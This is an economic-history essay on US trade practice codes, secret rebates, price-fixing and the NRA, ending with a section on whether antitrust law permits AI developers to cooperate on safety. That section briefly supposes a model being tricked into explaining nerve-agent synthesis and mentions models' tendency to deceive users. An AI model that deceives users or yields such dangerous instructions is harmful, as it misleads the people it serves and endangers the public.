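The Commission nevertheless maintained in its 1941 monograph that firms generally followed the rules voluntarily and that it needed compulsion in comparatively few cases, against a stubborn minority. It may have brought few cases because most firms complied, but also because competitors didn't notice violations or its lawyers were too busy to pursue them.

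Its evidence from the 1920s came mostly from the industries themselves. When the Federal Trade Commission asked them what their conferences had achieved, makers of insecticides and disinfectants replied that bribery and unethical practices were "now greatly reduced". The spice grinders predicted that the outstanding result of enforcing their rules would be to eliminate fraud against the public. These people knew their trades, so their answers deserve some weight, but they had helped to write the rules and were answering the agency that had approved them. An independent investigator could have examined companies' accounts for rebates and bribes before and after a conference, or bought their products and checked the labels. Without evidence of that kind, the claim of general compliance is plausible for some rules but unproven.

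The makers of woodworking machinery answered that price discrimination was practically at an end and that their relations with customers had improved. Even if this was true, they may have stopped either unfairly favouring some customers over others or offering discounts to anyone.

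## Did the codes help competitors fix prices?

According to the Federal Trade Commission, at least one of the codes it approved helped competitors fix prices. Cottonseed mills used their code to support a plan for uniform prices, and the Commission withdrew its approval after a long investigation. Few other codes received comparable scrutiny, although many contained similar rules. At least nine of the codes from the fiscal 1929 conferences condemned secret rebates, a rule that can protect customers from favouritism but can also shield sellers from competition.

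### What a secret discount does

Suppose five companies sell the same fertilizer at a list price of $30 a ton. Each extra ton costs $25 to make and deliver, and each company sells 1,000 tons a month. One company secretly offers its rivals' customers a rebate of $2 a ton and wins 200 tons from each rival. Its existing customers don't know about the rebate and keep paying $30. If the rivals find out, they match the cut, and every company again sells 1,000 tons, but at $28. Assume that buyers take 5,000 tons in total at either price.

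| Situation | Price-cutter's monthly profit | Each rival's monthly profit | Buyers' total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone charges $30 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $150,000 |
| One company gives a secret rebate | $7,400 | $4,000 | $148,400 |
| Everyone charges $28 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $140,000 |

The price-cutter gains $2,400 a month while its rebate stays secret. Once rivals match the rebate, the price-cutter earns $2,000 a month less than it did before offering it. Whether it offers the rebate depends on how long it expects to keep the rebate secret.

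Now suppose the companies adopt a code that bans secret discounts, and they obey it. A company may still cut its price, but it must announce the cut to everybody. Its rivals can match the cut the same day, before it wins any customers, so its profit would go straight from $5,000 to $3,000. The company therefore leaves its price at $30, and buyers pay $10,000 a month more than if the discount had spread. This can happen without any agreement to charge $30, as long as each company expects its rivals to see and match any cut.

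The ban can also help buyers. If one dealer in a town pays $28 and another pays $30, the first can undersell the second without running a better shop, and the second may never learn why he is losing business. Published prices let both dealers compare offers. In a trade with dozens of sellers, a company that can no longer favour a few customers may lower its price for all of them, because rivals may be too slow or lack the capacity to match every open cut. The ban is most dangerous where a few companies sell an identical product and watch one another closely.

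A rule against departing from published prices works in much the same way. A rule against selling below cost sets a minimum price. If fertilizer cost $25 a ton to supply and the makers added $4 for overheads and a return on investment, "cost" under the rule would be $29. A company selling at $28 would break the rule even though it took in $3 a ton more than the fertilizer cost to supply.

### The fertilizer code

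Companies that accounted for about 75 percent of the fertilizer industry's tonnage attended its conference in Washington on January 29, 1929. In June, the Commission announced that it had approved three Group I rules. The rule on sales below cost used the same narrow test as the grocery rule, and another rule dealt with defaming competitors.

The rule on secret rebates was much longer, with nine clauses describing ways to disguise a discount. A manufacturer could bill a customer at one price and accept less. It could truck the fertilizer for free, pay an "advertising" allowance, or mix a special formula without charging enough for it. It could sell for cash and then let the buyer pay later, or refund part of the price after the buyer had accepted the goods. It could also carry a solvent customer's debt on its books as overdue with no intention of collecting it.

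Some of these practices were plainly deceptive. One clause, for example, condemned hiring a customer's agent to influence the customer's business, which was close to bribery. Other clauses covered concessions that many buyers would have welcomed, such as free trucking or more time to pay.

The Commission explained in a note that it read all nine clauses as examples of secret rebating, so a company that openly offered free trucking to everybody did not break the rule. This limit was sensible, but it did not remove the danger in the numerical example, where the discount was worth offering only because it was secret. The rule's wording is consistent with both honest competition and price fixing. Manufacturers who set prices independently had good reason to want honest invoices, and those who followed a common price would have needed to close the same loopholes.

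### What competitors could lawfully tell one another

In five cases in the 1920s, the Supreme Court established that competitors could exchange facts about past business, but could not agree on what to charge or use the facts to enforce such an agreement. In *American Column* (1921), it condemned the hardwood makers' exchange, in which members reported individual sales and the association's staff urged them not to overproduce. In *Linseed Oil* (1923), it condemned an arrangement among twelve companies that had to explain departures from their listed prices and could forfeit a deposit for breaking the rules. In *Maple Flooring* (1925), it let manufacturers circulate average costs, freight rates and figures on past sales, because the government had not shown that they had agreed on prices or output. In *Cement* (1925), it let manufacturers share details of particular building contracts, which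 helped them catch contractors who ordered more cement than a job required. In *Trenton Potteries* (1927), which concerned bathroom pottery, it confirmed that price-fixing was illegal even if the prices were reasonable.

Kirat and Marty write in *From the First World War to the National Recovery Administration (1917-1935)* that the Court's opposition to regulated competition gradually faded during the decade. The 1925 decisions help explain why the Commission would accept an exchange of past prices but struck out the barn-equipment makers' plan to circulate current ones.

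On February 3, 1922, soon after the hardwood decision, Hoover sent Attorney General Daugherty a list of association activities and asked which were lawful. The list included uniform cost accounting, standard grades, credit information, joint advertising, and statistics on production, stocks and prices. Hoover suggested that associations send their statistics to the Commerce Department, which would publish them for customers as well as competitors.

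Daugherty replied later that month that he saw nothing illegal in most of the listed activities, as long as nobody used them to restrict production or raise prices. But he called this view tentative because he could not know in advance how a plan would work, and he said he would prosecute if it suppressed competition.

Daugherty's caution was reasonable because the same statistics could serve either purpose. But it meant that an association, like the printers with their letter from Hurley, could learn only afterwards whether its plan was legal. Hoover's proposal to publish the figures dealt with part of the problem. Customers would have learned as much as sellers, and industry totals and averages would not have shown rivals which company had secretly cut its price, as figures for individual firms could.

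Competitors trying to fix prices also needed accurate figures. In October 1929 the Commission approved a Group I rule in which makers of kraft paper, the strong brown paper used for wrapping and bags, condemned false reports of capacity, production, sales, orders or shipments. Accurate statistics could help a mill plan its output, as Hoover hoped, and also notice when a competitor was suddenly shipping much more than usual.

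### Cottonseed

Cottonseed mills crushed seed for oil and meal. They bought much of the seed from farmers through agents and cotton gins, and the price they paid for it was the most contentious one. A mill that wanted more seed could offer a secret premium, just as a fertilizer company could offer a secret rebate. If the mills stopped paying premiums, farmers would lose the benefit of competition for their crop.

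The mills held their conference in Memphis on July 24, 1928. It covered 14 Southern states, and about 95 percent of the industry by volume took part. The rules the Commission approved that October condemned rebates, bonuses, confidential prices, and price discrimination that might substantially lessen competition. They also left each mill to set its own prices for the seed it bought and the products it sold, which on paper ruled out a price agreement. The Group II rules dealt with matters such as excessive commissions to seed agents, where to weigh the seed, and a uniform purchase contract.

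Rule 5 treated secret violations of even Group II rules as unfair competition. A mill that secretly paid its agents more than its rivals thought proper could be accused of unlawful conduct. The Commission rescinded Rule 5 on May 27, 1929. When the kraft-paper makers adopted a rule on secret violations a month later, the Commission accepted it only as a Group II rule.

Later in 1929 the Senate passed two resolutions about the cottonseed industry. The first asked the Commission to investigate allegations that mills had combined to lower and fix the price of seed, and to sell meal at a fixed price under threat of boycott. The second concerned charges that mills were buying up cotton gins to destroy the competitive market for seed, and it required public hearings.

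The Commission began work that December. Its staff examined the correspondence of mills and trade associations and interviewed farmers, ginners, brokers and officials. It opened hearings in Washington on June 2, 1930, and continued them in 12 Southern cities. The printed record ran to about 15,700 pages before the Commission filed its summary, *Report on cottonseed industry* (1933). In June 1930 this inquiry and two others, into newsprint and peanuts, occupied 11 of the Commission's investigating lawyers, about a quarter of the total. The Commission could hardly have examined many of its codes so thoroughly.

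The Federal Trade Commission sent its summary to the Senate on May 19, 1933. It had found that members of the industry had abused the rules both individually and through their trade association, the National Cottonseed Products Association. The association's divisions had added to and subtracted from the rules by adopting "interpretations". Some mill operators and their employees had misrepresented the rules' meaning and purpose to seed sellers. A farmer who asked for a better price would have found it hard to check what a mill told him about a government-approved code. The Commission concluded that these abuses had made the association's price-uniformity plan more effective. It rescinded its approval of the whole code and ordered complaints against practices that it believed unduly restrained competition.

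The complaints were accusations, and the mills could still contest them. The Commission's account of its own code is more persuasive, because the Commission had promoted the programme for years and was now admitting that the mills had used it against the farmers who sold to them. The account also shows that the rule about individual judgment had achieved little. The Commission had reviewed the code's text in 1928, but the mills applied the rules with their own additions and omissions.

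### The Sugar Institute

The Sugar Institute's members wrote their own code of ethics and took it to the Justice Department instead of using a trade practice conference. But their rules against secret discounts resembled those in many of the Commission's codes, and one refiner's private notes show how the rules worked.

Fourteen companies with nearly all of the country's cane-sugar refining capacity formed the Sugar Institute in December 1927, after several years of falling profit margins. They had previously supplied more than 80 percent of the sugar Americans consumed, according to the trial court in *United States v. Sugar Institute* (1934). In their code they called for an end to all discrimination between customers, and they agreed to sell only at prices and on terms they had announced openly.

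The Justice Department reviewed this code, and the refiners considered it approved. They then added long "interpretations", which the department had not approved. When one refiner questioned whether the Institute could lawfully enforce these additions, its lawyer replied that they were essential because nobody writing a code could foresee every circumstance.

The government sued on March 30, 1931, and won in the trial court in 1934. The refiners appealed, and the Supreme Court ruled against them in *Sugar Institute v. United States* (1936). According to the decision's official summary, the Court objected to "the steps taken to secure undeviating adherence" to the announced prices and terms. It did not object to announcing prices openly, which had been a custom in the trade before the Institute existed. Because every refiner's sugar was much the same, prices already tended to be uniform, and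 the Court thought this made the remaining opportunities for competition more important. Time magazine reported that the Institute closed after nine years, five of them spent in litigation.

*Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, by the economists David Genesove and Wallace Mullin (2001), studies the Institute through the notes of Louis Placé, vice president of a mid-sized Philadelphia refinery. Between January 1929 and mid-1930, Placé wrote more than 500 pages about the Institute's meetings and the conversations around them. Only about six executives at his company read the notes, so he could be candid. At the trial he claimed he had regularly destroyed them.

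Genesove and Mullin first asked whether the Institute had raised prices. Sugar suits this question because refining is simple. A refiner needs 1.075 pounds of raw sugar to make a pound of refined sugar, and raw sugar makes up most of the cost. Under the Institute, refiners' margin over the cost of raw sugar was about 20 to 25 cents per hundred pounds higher than in the three years before it. The share of the price left after all variable costs more than doubled, to about three-quarters of its level in 1892, when a single company had 92 percent of the market.

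The comparison uses list prices, but secret discounts had been widespread before the Institute. If the Institute reduced those discounts, the prices customers paid rose by more than the estimate. Something else could have raised margins at the same time, though buyers behaved as if American sugar had become expensive. Imports of refined sugar grew from less than half a percent of consumption to 6 percent in the Institute's first year, and Coca-Cola, the largest buyer, switched entirely to foreign suppliers.

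According to the notes, refiners had a long-standing custom that announced price cuts took effect at once, but increases took effect only after a day. Rivals often matched a cut within minutes, and customers knew to wait for them. As in the fertilizer example, a refiner could therefore gain nothing by cutting its price openly and had to use secret discounts to win customers.

The Institute tried to prevent every form of such discounts. A refiner might sell good sugar as "water-damaged", so members had to report the amount, location, price and reason for each sale of damaged sugar. A refiner might let a favoured customer pay late, so the Institute fixed the time allowed for the cash discount. It also banned quantity discounts and long-term contracts. It stopped brokers from storing sugar because a broker could hide a price cut in a low storage charge. Large buyers in Buffalo preferred delivery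 by barge and asked for it even if they had to pay the much higher rail rate. The Institute refused because it feared that barges would make new discounts possible.

Members still cheated. One refiner gave a secret concession to a Detroit chain store that switched to it from a rival, and it also overpaid truckers who then did a few hours of "free" work for certain customers. The Institute's investigators looked for such cases, and members argued over the evidence at weekly meetings. An investigator once produced an invoice that seemed to prove a forbidden sale, but Placé examined it and decided it merely reflected the accused company's bookkeeping. The meetings helped members avoid a price war over a misunderstanding. When the cheating was real, the offender usually stopped, or the others copied the concession. Members threatened to abandon the code only in the South, where violations were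 common.

Genesove and Mullin found no sign that the Institute ever directly set prices or divided the market. The largest refiner proposed market shares twice in 1929, but neither proposal was adopted. The refiners instead raised prices by agreeing on the other terms of sale.

In court, the refiners said that they wanted to end discrimination and comply with the Clayton Act. Genesove and Mullin reply that the refiners never explained why they had to act together, since each could have stopped discriminating by itself. A refiner that stopped alone might have lost customers to rivals that still gave discounts, so the refiners' argument has some merit. But it does not explain the Buffalo decision, because the Institute could have offered every buyer in the city delivery by barge on the same terms.

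### How typical were cottonseed and sugar?

We cannot tell from these two cases how many of the roughly 150 trade practice conferences led to higher prices. The cottonseed industry was investigated because senators had heard allegations of price-fixing, and the sugar industry was sued. Investigators would have had no reason to examine the letters of an industry that used its code only to stop false labels.

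Both industries were also unusually well suited to coordination. They sold fairly uniform products, and their associations kept adapting the rules after officials had reviewed them. The sugar refiners also had weekly meetings and investigators. Their main domestic competitors, the beet-sugar companies, had their own association with a nearly identical code, and the trial court in *United States v. Sugar Institute* found that the two groups held joint meetings and acted together. Jewellers or grocers would have found it much harder to track every discount on thousands of different goods.

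A code alone was probably not enough to fix prices. Competitors also needed a way to find out who was breaking it, and the Commission did little to stop them from creating one. The kraft-paper makers wanted a permanent committee to investigate violations. The Commission would not include the committee in their code but, as with the face-brick makers, said it did not object to the industry having one.

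Competitors did not need a code to keep their prices uniform. Cement makers had used a common pricing formula since about 1903, more than a decade before the Commission existed. They took the announced price at certain mills, added the rail freight from each mill to the customer's town, and quoted the lowest total. If one mill's price was $1.50 a barrel with 40 cents of freight, and another's was $1.60 with 20 cents, every manufacturer would quote $1.80, even in a sealed bid. Their trade association, the Cement Institute, supplied the freight rates. In June 1933 the Commission told the Senate that this system tended to lessen competition. It suggested that each manufacturer instead quote a price at its own mill, without knowing how its competitors would set theirs.

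## Why were the codes rewritten in 1930–31, and what happened when codes became compulsory in 1933?

In the year beginning July 1930, the Federal Trade Commission revised the codes of 62 industries, rewording many rules it had already approved and withdrawing its approval from others. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 instead let industries write rules on prices, output and wages. Once the President approved these rules, they bound every firm in the trade, and firms that followed them were exempt from the antitrust laws. The Supreme Court struck this system down in May 1935, and industries went back to trade practice conferences.

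### The revision of 1930–31

The Federal Trade Commission reviewed 50 of the codes in the first months of the fiscal year. It reaffirmed eight, changed 42 and sent the changes to the industries, whose replies it was still considering when its annual report went to press. The Commission had held only 125 conferences by June 1930, so the revision affected about half of the programme's codes.

The Commission did not give its reasons in the report. The same five commissioners served from February 1929 until September 1932, so a change of membership cannot explain the revision. They had approved the barn-equipment and fertilizer codes. They may have disagreed about the revision, but the Commission reported the results without saying how anyone voted.

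The courts had given them reason to be cautious. By June 1931 the federal appeals courts had decided 63 of the Federal Trade Commission's cases against it and 39 in its favour. Two large disputes accounted for 37 of the 63 losses, but 28 separate defeats was still a poor record. In the *Raladam* case, over the supposed obesity cure, the appeals court assumed that Congress had created the Commission to help enforce the antitrust laws and that its powers went no further. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Raladam* could not have started the revision, because it came in May 1931 and the Commission had already listed the revision of "certain rules" among its activities for the year ending June 1930.

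The Justice Department was also becoming stricter. William Mitchell, Hoover's Attorney General, told the American Bar Association in October 1929 that he intended to enforce the antitrust laws vigorously. His department sued the Sugar Institute in March 1931. It also won a case against the makers of bolts, nuts and rivets, who had formed an association and standardized their sizes as Hoover recommended. According to Time magazine, the industry had lost $3 million in 1925 and was making $7 million a year by the time a federal judge ordered the association dissolved. If the Commission left broad rules in its codes, Justice might prosecute firms for conduct the Commission had approved. But the Commission did not mention any request from Justice when it reported the revision, so the evidence that pressure from Justice contributed to it is circumstantial.

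The investigation of the cottonseed industry, whose code the Commission had approved, probably mattered too. In fiscal 1931 the Commission spent about $72,000 on the investigation, roughly twice what it spent on the whole conference programme.

The Commission held only 13 conferences in fiscal 1931, down from 57 the year before, although 23 applications were pending when the year began. The revision may have put some industries off by showing that an approved rule could be withdrawn. The deepening Depression may also have contributed, as may a fire in August 1930 that wrecked the Commission's building and disrupted its work for more than a month. The slump in conferences outlasted that disruption. The Commission counted about 150 conferences before the compulsory codes began in 1933, which means that it held only about a dozen in the two years after June 1931.

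### The millwork code

Makers of doors, window frames and other millwork met in Chicago on May 15, 1928, and adopted 18 resolutions. The firms that took part had more than 85 percent of the industry's volume. The Commission published its version of the rules that July and replaced it in 1931. A trade-press notice, *Federal Trade Commission Re-Words and Re-Groups Trade Practice Rules of Millwork Industry*, gives the new text of the Group I rules.

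| Rule of 1928 | Action in 1931 | What the new text condemns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replaced | Maliciously inducing a breach of contract by false or deceptive means, with the purpose and effect of unduly harming competitors |
| 2 | Replaced | False marking or branding that misleads buyers about quantity, quality, grade or substance |
| 3 | Replaced | Selling by any false means likely to deceive customers about quantity, quality, substance or size |
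| 4 | Replaced | Secret rebates or special services that are meant to injure a competitor, do injure one, and may substantially lessen competition, tend to create a monopoly or unreasonably restrain trade |
| 5 | Replaced | Price discrimination that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly, with several exceptions |
| 6 and 7 | Withdrawn from Group I | |
| 8, 9, 14, 16 and 17 | Withdrawn from Group II | |
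| 10 | Replaced by Rule A in Group II | The industry merely approves a definition of a "qualified wholesale distributor" |

The notice lists the seven withdrawn rules only by number, without their 1928 wording, so the new conditions cannot be identified from it. It does show how narrow the Group I rules had become. Rule 5 copies section 2 of the Clayton Act almost word for word, including a seller's right to choose its own customers, so a company that broke the rule was already breaking the statute.

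The rule on secret rebates changed the most in practice if its older version resembled the broad bans in other codes. The company that secretly cut prices in the earlier fertilizer example only wanted more business. Under the 1931 millwork rule, the Commission would have had to show that the company meant to injure a competitor and that the rebate threatened competition. The Commission could still use the rule against a large firm trying to bankrupt a small one, but the rule did little to help an industry stop ordinary discounting.

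The wording suggests that the Commission revised its Group I rules to match what it could hope to defend in court and what the Justice Department would tolerate. The Commission also told the millwork industry to quote the rules exactly as published, with the same grouping, numbering and lettering, which made it harder for an association to present a Group II rule as if it were law.

### The Swope Plan

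While the Commission was narrowing its codes, some business leaders were asking for much stronger ones. In September 1931 Gerald Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed that every company that had at least 50 employees and did business in more than one state should join a trade association. The associations would standardize accounting, share information about sales and inventories, and coordinate production with consumption, all under federal supervision. Joining would be voluntary for about three years and then required by law. In return, companies would provide their workers with life insurance, pensions and unemployment insurance.

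Swope argued that companies could not keep workers employed if each had to guess what its rivals would produce. In the 1920s, Hoover had said much the same about the business cycle. But under Hoover's plan, each company would see the industry's figures and decide for itself how much to make. Under Swope's, the association could coordinate that decision, and large companies had to join.

Hoover, by then President, rejected the plan as a gigantic proposal for monopoly and doubted that it was constitutional. Kirat and Marty argue that his refusal was consistent with his earlier views, and his dislike of cartels in the 1920s supports their argument. He objected to letting an industry use compulsion to control its own output and prices, but not to all compulsion, since he had supported a tax to close surplus coal mines.

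### Did business get the law it wanted?

Less than two years after Hoover rejected Swope's plan, Franklin Roosevelt signed a law that adopted much of it. Roosevelt set up the National Recovery Administration (NRA) to run the new codes. *The origins of the National Recovery Administration* (Himmelberg, 1976) presents the law as the culmination of a twelve-year campaign by business to weaken the antitrust laws.

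Business had wanted legal protection for years. The printers had relied on Hurley's letter for it, and Swope wanted trade associations to have both that protection and power over outsiders. Kirat and Marty also treat the 1933 law as a continuation of Swope's proposals. On this view, the revision of 1930–31 helped the campaign by showing associations that they could get little more from the Commission unless Congress changed the law.

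Other historians give more weight to people outside business. Ellis Hawley's *The New Deal and the Problem of Monopoly* (1966) describes the law as combining conflicting aims, with support from businessmen who wanted higher prices, planners who wanted government direction and reformers who still believed in competition. Labour also had a large influence on the law. In April 1933 the Senate passed Senator Hugo Black's bill to ban from interstate commerce goods made by people who worked more than 30 hours a week. Roosevelt's advisers drafted the recovery law partly as an alternative, and it guaranteed workers the right to bargain collectively, which many employers had long opposed.

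Himmelberg's thesis explains the antitrust exemption better than it explains the law as a whole. Business had wanted antitrust relief throughout the 1920s, under Republican presidents, but Congress had not granted it. Kirat and Marty (2020) call it a paradox that Roosevelt revived plans that Hoover, the champion of cooperation among firms, had rejected. The Depression and the 1932 election had made Congress willing to try almost anything that promised jobs, and business had a proposal ready.

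### How an industry's rules became law

In June 1933, Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act, which was to last two years. A trade association could submit a code of fair competition, and the President could approve it if the association was truly representative, did not unfairly exclude firms from membership, and had not designed the code to promote monopoly or oppress small companies. The President could add conditions to protect consumers, workers or competitors. He could also impose a code on an industry that did not submit one, according to an outline of the Act by the International Labour Organization (ILO). Every code had to include maximum hours, minimum wages and the right to collective bargaining.

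An approved code applied to the whole industry, including firms that had voted against it. Violating it in any transaction in or affecting interstate commerce was a crime, with a fine of up to $500 for each day the violation continued. Federal prosecutors could also ask a court to order the firm to comply, or the Federal Trade Commission could treat the violation as an unfair method of competition. The Act exempted from the antitrust laws any conduct that complied with an approved code.

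The first code, for cotton textiles, took effect in July 1933. It set minimum wages of $12 a week in the South and $13 in the North and limited mills to two 40-hour shifts a week. The shift limit reduced how much cloth each mill could make, whatever the demand, and the Commission could never have approved such a rule at a conference. Within two years the government had approved more than 500 codes, many of which restricted sales below cost or required firms to report their prices to an industry committee.

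The exemption and the compulsion solved different problems for companies that wanted higher prices. In the fertilizer example, buyers paid $10,000 a month more at $30 a ton than at $28. If the five companies had agreed on the $30 price before 1933, their customers could have sued for three times the overcharge, or $30,000 for each month. An approved code that set the price at $30 removed that risk.

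The exemption alone would not have stopped a company from cheating. The secret price-cutter in the example earned an extra $2,400 a month until its rivals found out. If it broke a compulsory code every day for a 30-day month, it could be fined up to $15,000. At the maximum fine, cheating would lose money on average once the chance of conviction exceeded 16 percent. Compulsory codes also bound companies that had never agreed to the price, which no voluntary association could do.

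Compulsory codes could still have helped industries enforce rules on labels, wages or safety without an antitrust exemption, since none of those rules require competitors to fix prices. With only the exemption, firms would have been like exporters under the 1918 Webb-Pomerene Act, who could cooperate abroad but could not force other exporters to join them. The 1933 Act introduced both changes at once, so it is hard to separate their effects.

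### Enforcing the codes

The government relied first on publicity. A firm that accepted the rules could display a blue eagle, and Hugh Johnson, the former general who ran the NRA, urged the public to buy only where they saw it. The economist Taylor recounts that the emblem appeared on chewing-gum wrappers and clothing labels, and that two film starlets had its outline tanned onto their backs. Firms that broke the rules were supposed to lose the eagle. Losing it was a stronger penalty than an association could impose on its own, but it worked only if shoppers noticed the emblem and cared about it, so a department store had more to fear than a maker of industrial machinery.

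The Federal Trade Commission investigated cases that the NRA sent it. In the year to June 1934, it received 100 and completed 76. The cases ranged from one company's alleged breach of its labour rules to a survey of a code's effects on producers in several states. The NRA sent 336 more the following year. The Commission usually consulted the NRA before taking formal action, so that officials could first try to persuade the firm to comply.

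Small firms complained that larger competitors were using the codes against them. The Act forbade codes that permitted monopolies, yet it exempted conduct under the codes from the antitrust laws, and nobody had settled the boundary between the two provisions. In January 1934 Roosevelt ordered that anyone dissatisfied with another agency's handling of a complaint about monopolistic practices could have it transferred to the Commission. If the Commission found that the practice did not violate the statutes it enforced, it had to send the complaint to the Justice Department. The order gave small firms a second hearing by officials who had not helped to write the code.

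Some officials were losing faith in price-fixing by then. In a December 1934 speech published by the Federal Trade Commission, Commissioner March said experience under the NRA had shown that fixing fair prices was dangerous and virtually impossible. He quoted Donald Richberg, a senior NRA official, as saying that a democratic people "will not tolerate the idea of price fixing by private agreement". March was hardly neutral, since he wanted industries to return to his own agency's conferences, but Richberg had helped to draft the 1933 Act.

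### Prices, output and compliance

Industrial output rose sharply between March and July 1933, before most codes existed, and fell back in the autumn. Some factories had hurried to produce goods before the codes raised wages. Roosevelt had also taken the country off the gold standard that spring, which pushed prices up. Simply comparing output or prices before and after June 1933 therefore cannot isolate the effects of the codes.

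Economists at the Brookings Institution concluded in 1935 that the NRA had, on the whole, slowed the recovery. Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian reached a similar conclusion in *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression* (2004) by comparing a mathematical model of a competitive economy with one in which firms in some industries could collude if they paid higher wages. In their model, collusion and high wages accounted for about 60 percent of the gap between actual output and its long-term trend in the later 1930s. This estimate does not measure the effect of the codes alone, because the model covers the years to 1939 and the codes ended in 1935. Cole and Ohanian attribute the later effects to weak antitrust enforcement and new labour laws.

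Gauti Eggertsson's *Was the New Deal Contractionary?* (2012) reaches the opposite conclusion. When interest rates are near zero and people expect prices to fall, they have reason to postpone spending. A policy that raises prices can change that expectation and encourage them to buy sooner. In his model, the 1933 Act therefore increased output, though the same policy would have reduced it in normal times. The disagreement is mainly about the state of the economy in 1933. Both models assume that the codes raised prices or wages, which has to be checked industry by industry.

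Mark Chicu, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth studied cement in *Cementing the Case for Collusion under the National Recovery Administration* (2013), using census returns from individual plants. Before the code, a plant tended to charge more when its nearest neighbour had higher costs, as you would expect if the two competed for the same customers. Under the code, that relationship disappeared. Cement makers had already been using a common pricing formula for about 30 years, so the result suggests that some competition had survived the formula and that the code removed it.

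Cement was a favourable case because every plant made much the same product. Barbara Alexander's *Failed Cooperation in Heterogeneous Industries Under the National Recovery Administration* (1997) argues that codes broke down where firms had very different costs. A price that barely keeps an old factory open gives a modern one a large profit on every extra sale, so the modern factory has more to gain by undercutting that price. The two owners will also disagree about the minimum price. Her argument helps explain why many firms stopped complying in 1934 even though the law had not changed.

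The codes therefore seem to have restricted competition considerably in some industries and much less in others. Legal force made price agreements easier to keep, but firms with different costs still had different interests. Firms also had to believe the codes would be enforced, and the government could not prosecute violations in hundreds of industries at once.

### The *Schechter* decision

The Schechter brothers ran wholesale poultry slaughterhouses in Brooklyn. They bought live chickens, most of which came from other states, and sold them to local butchers and shopkeepers. Roosevelt had approved a code for New York's live-poultry trade on April 13, 1934. According to the Supreme Court's opinion on FindLaw, the code had eight articles, including ones on hours, wages and trade practices. One rule stopped wholesalers from letting customers pick out individual chickens, so a butcher had to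 take whatever came out of the coop. A jury convicted the brothers of breaking this rule and several others.

On May 27, 1935, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the brothers on two grounds. First, it held that Congress had given away its power to make law, because the Act did not define fair competition and left the President almost free to approve whatever rules an industry proposed. The Court added that Congress could not give this power to trade associations either, however well they knew their industries. Second, it held that the code regulated business inside one state. The chickens' interstate journey ended at the slaughterhouse, and the brothers' local sales and the wages and hours of their workers affected interstate commerce only indirectly.

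The Court contrasted the codes with the Federal Trade Commission Act, whose ban on unfair methods of competition was also vague. Under that Act, the Commission had to bring a complaint against a particular firm, hear evidence and make findings that a court could review. Under the 1933 Act, an industry wrote general rules in advance, and a firm that broke them could be convicted of a crime.

New York's live-poultry trade had also held a trade practice conference, according to March's list. If letting a butcher choose his chickens had broken only a conference rule, the Commission could at most have ordered the brothers to stop, and they could not have gone to prison for it.

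### The return to conferences

The decision ended the compulsory codes, but Congress extended a reduced version of the 1933 Act until April 1, 1936. In September 1935 Roosevelt let the Commission approve the trade practice rules in voluntary agreements under that law. An industry could now either hold an ordinary conference or make a voluntary agreement, which had to include labour provisions approved by the President.

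The voluntary agreement offered little extra antitrust protection. The Federal Trade Commission explained that the exemption covered only the labour provisions and those trade practices that did not break existing law. It therefore did not protect firms that agreed with their rivals on prices, and firms did not need it to agree on a lawful labelling rule. The Commission said that a conference gave similar assurance because the Commission would not approve an unlawful rule. After the cottonseed code, however, firms had reason to worry that the Commission could change its mind.

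Demand for conferences recovered even though industries had lost their power to bind outsiders. Commissioner Robert Freer (1936) told makers of toilet goods that the Commission had sponsored nearly 200 conferences and that requests had recently increased a great deal. He maintained that an overwhelming majority of firms observed the rules, but he gave no figures. Industries evidently still found a list of forbidden practices useful, even without an antitrust exemption. Some may also have wanted guidance on the Robinson-Patman Act, passed that June to strengthen the law against price discrimination.

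The Commission was better able to enforce its Group I rules than in 1930. In 1934 the Supreme Court upheld the Commission's order against candy makers who sold sweets through games of chance, and accepted that "unfair methods of competition" had no fixed definition. In the year to June 1935 the appeals courts ruled for the Commission in all ten of its cases. The Robinson-Patman Act also covered harm to competition among a seller's customers, which judges in New York had refused to consider in the 1920s.

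The Commission also made the rules more public. The Federal Register (1937), the government's official daily record, published the rules for makers of tubular pipings and trimmings that April. According to the Commission's monograph for the Temporary National Economic Committee, every member of an industry later received a copy of that industry's rules and could sign a form promising to follow them. A firm that refused still had to obey the law, but its competitors could no longer have it fined for charging too little.

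## Could a federal agency's approval protect an AI safety code from antitrust law?

The antitrust exemption of 1933 ended with the compulsory codes, and Congress has not given AI developers a new one. As of December 2026, a federal agency could promise not to sue developers over a safety code it had approved, but it usually could not stop anyone else from suing. The main exception is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President approve agreements among competitors that help meet a threat to national defence.

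This became a practical problem on September 12, 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. The four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace over nine hours that day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers had already asked the government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

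Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but no agency has a general power to waive the Sherman Act. How much developers need a waiver depends on whether they want to share information, use the same tests or jointly hold back their products.

### Sharing safety information

Suppose a developer finds a way to trick its own model into explaining how to make a nerve agent, and warns its rivals so that they can check theirs. Each company still decides for itself what to build, when to release it and what to charge. A court would judge the exchange under the rule of reason and would probably find little harm to competition.

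The antitrust risk grows if a developer's warning about a fault includes its business plans. If the developer adds that the fault will delay its next model by three months, its rivals can look for the same fault, but they can also put off their own launches. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in its trade-association cases of the 1920s. Developers could reduce this risk by reporting only the fault and the repair, or by sending reports through an independent body that removes names and dates.

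OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have left out unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention. They also had commercial reasons not to show a rival their next product, so the episode is weak evidence that antitrust law deterred them.

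The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats for cybersecurity purposes. Felstead sees some merit in reading the Act to cover AI safety research, but thinks Congress would be wiser to mention AI explicitly. Information about how to steal a model's code fits the existing wording much better than information about a model's tendency to deceive its users. Congress also passed the Act for only ten years, and the Act has depended on short extensions since September 2025.

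### Adopting common tests

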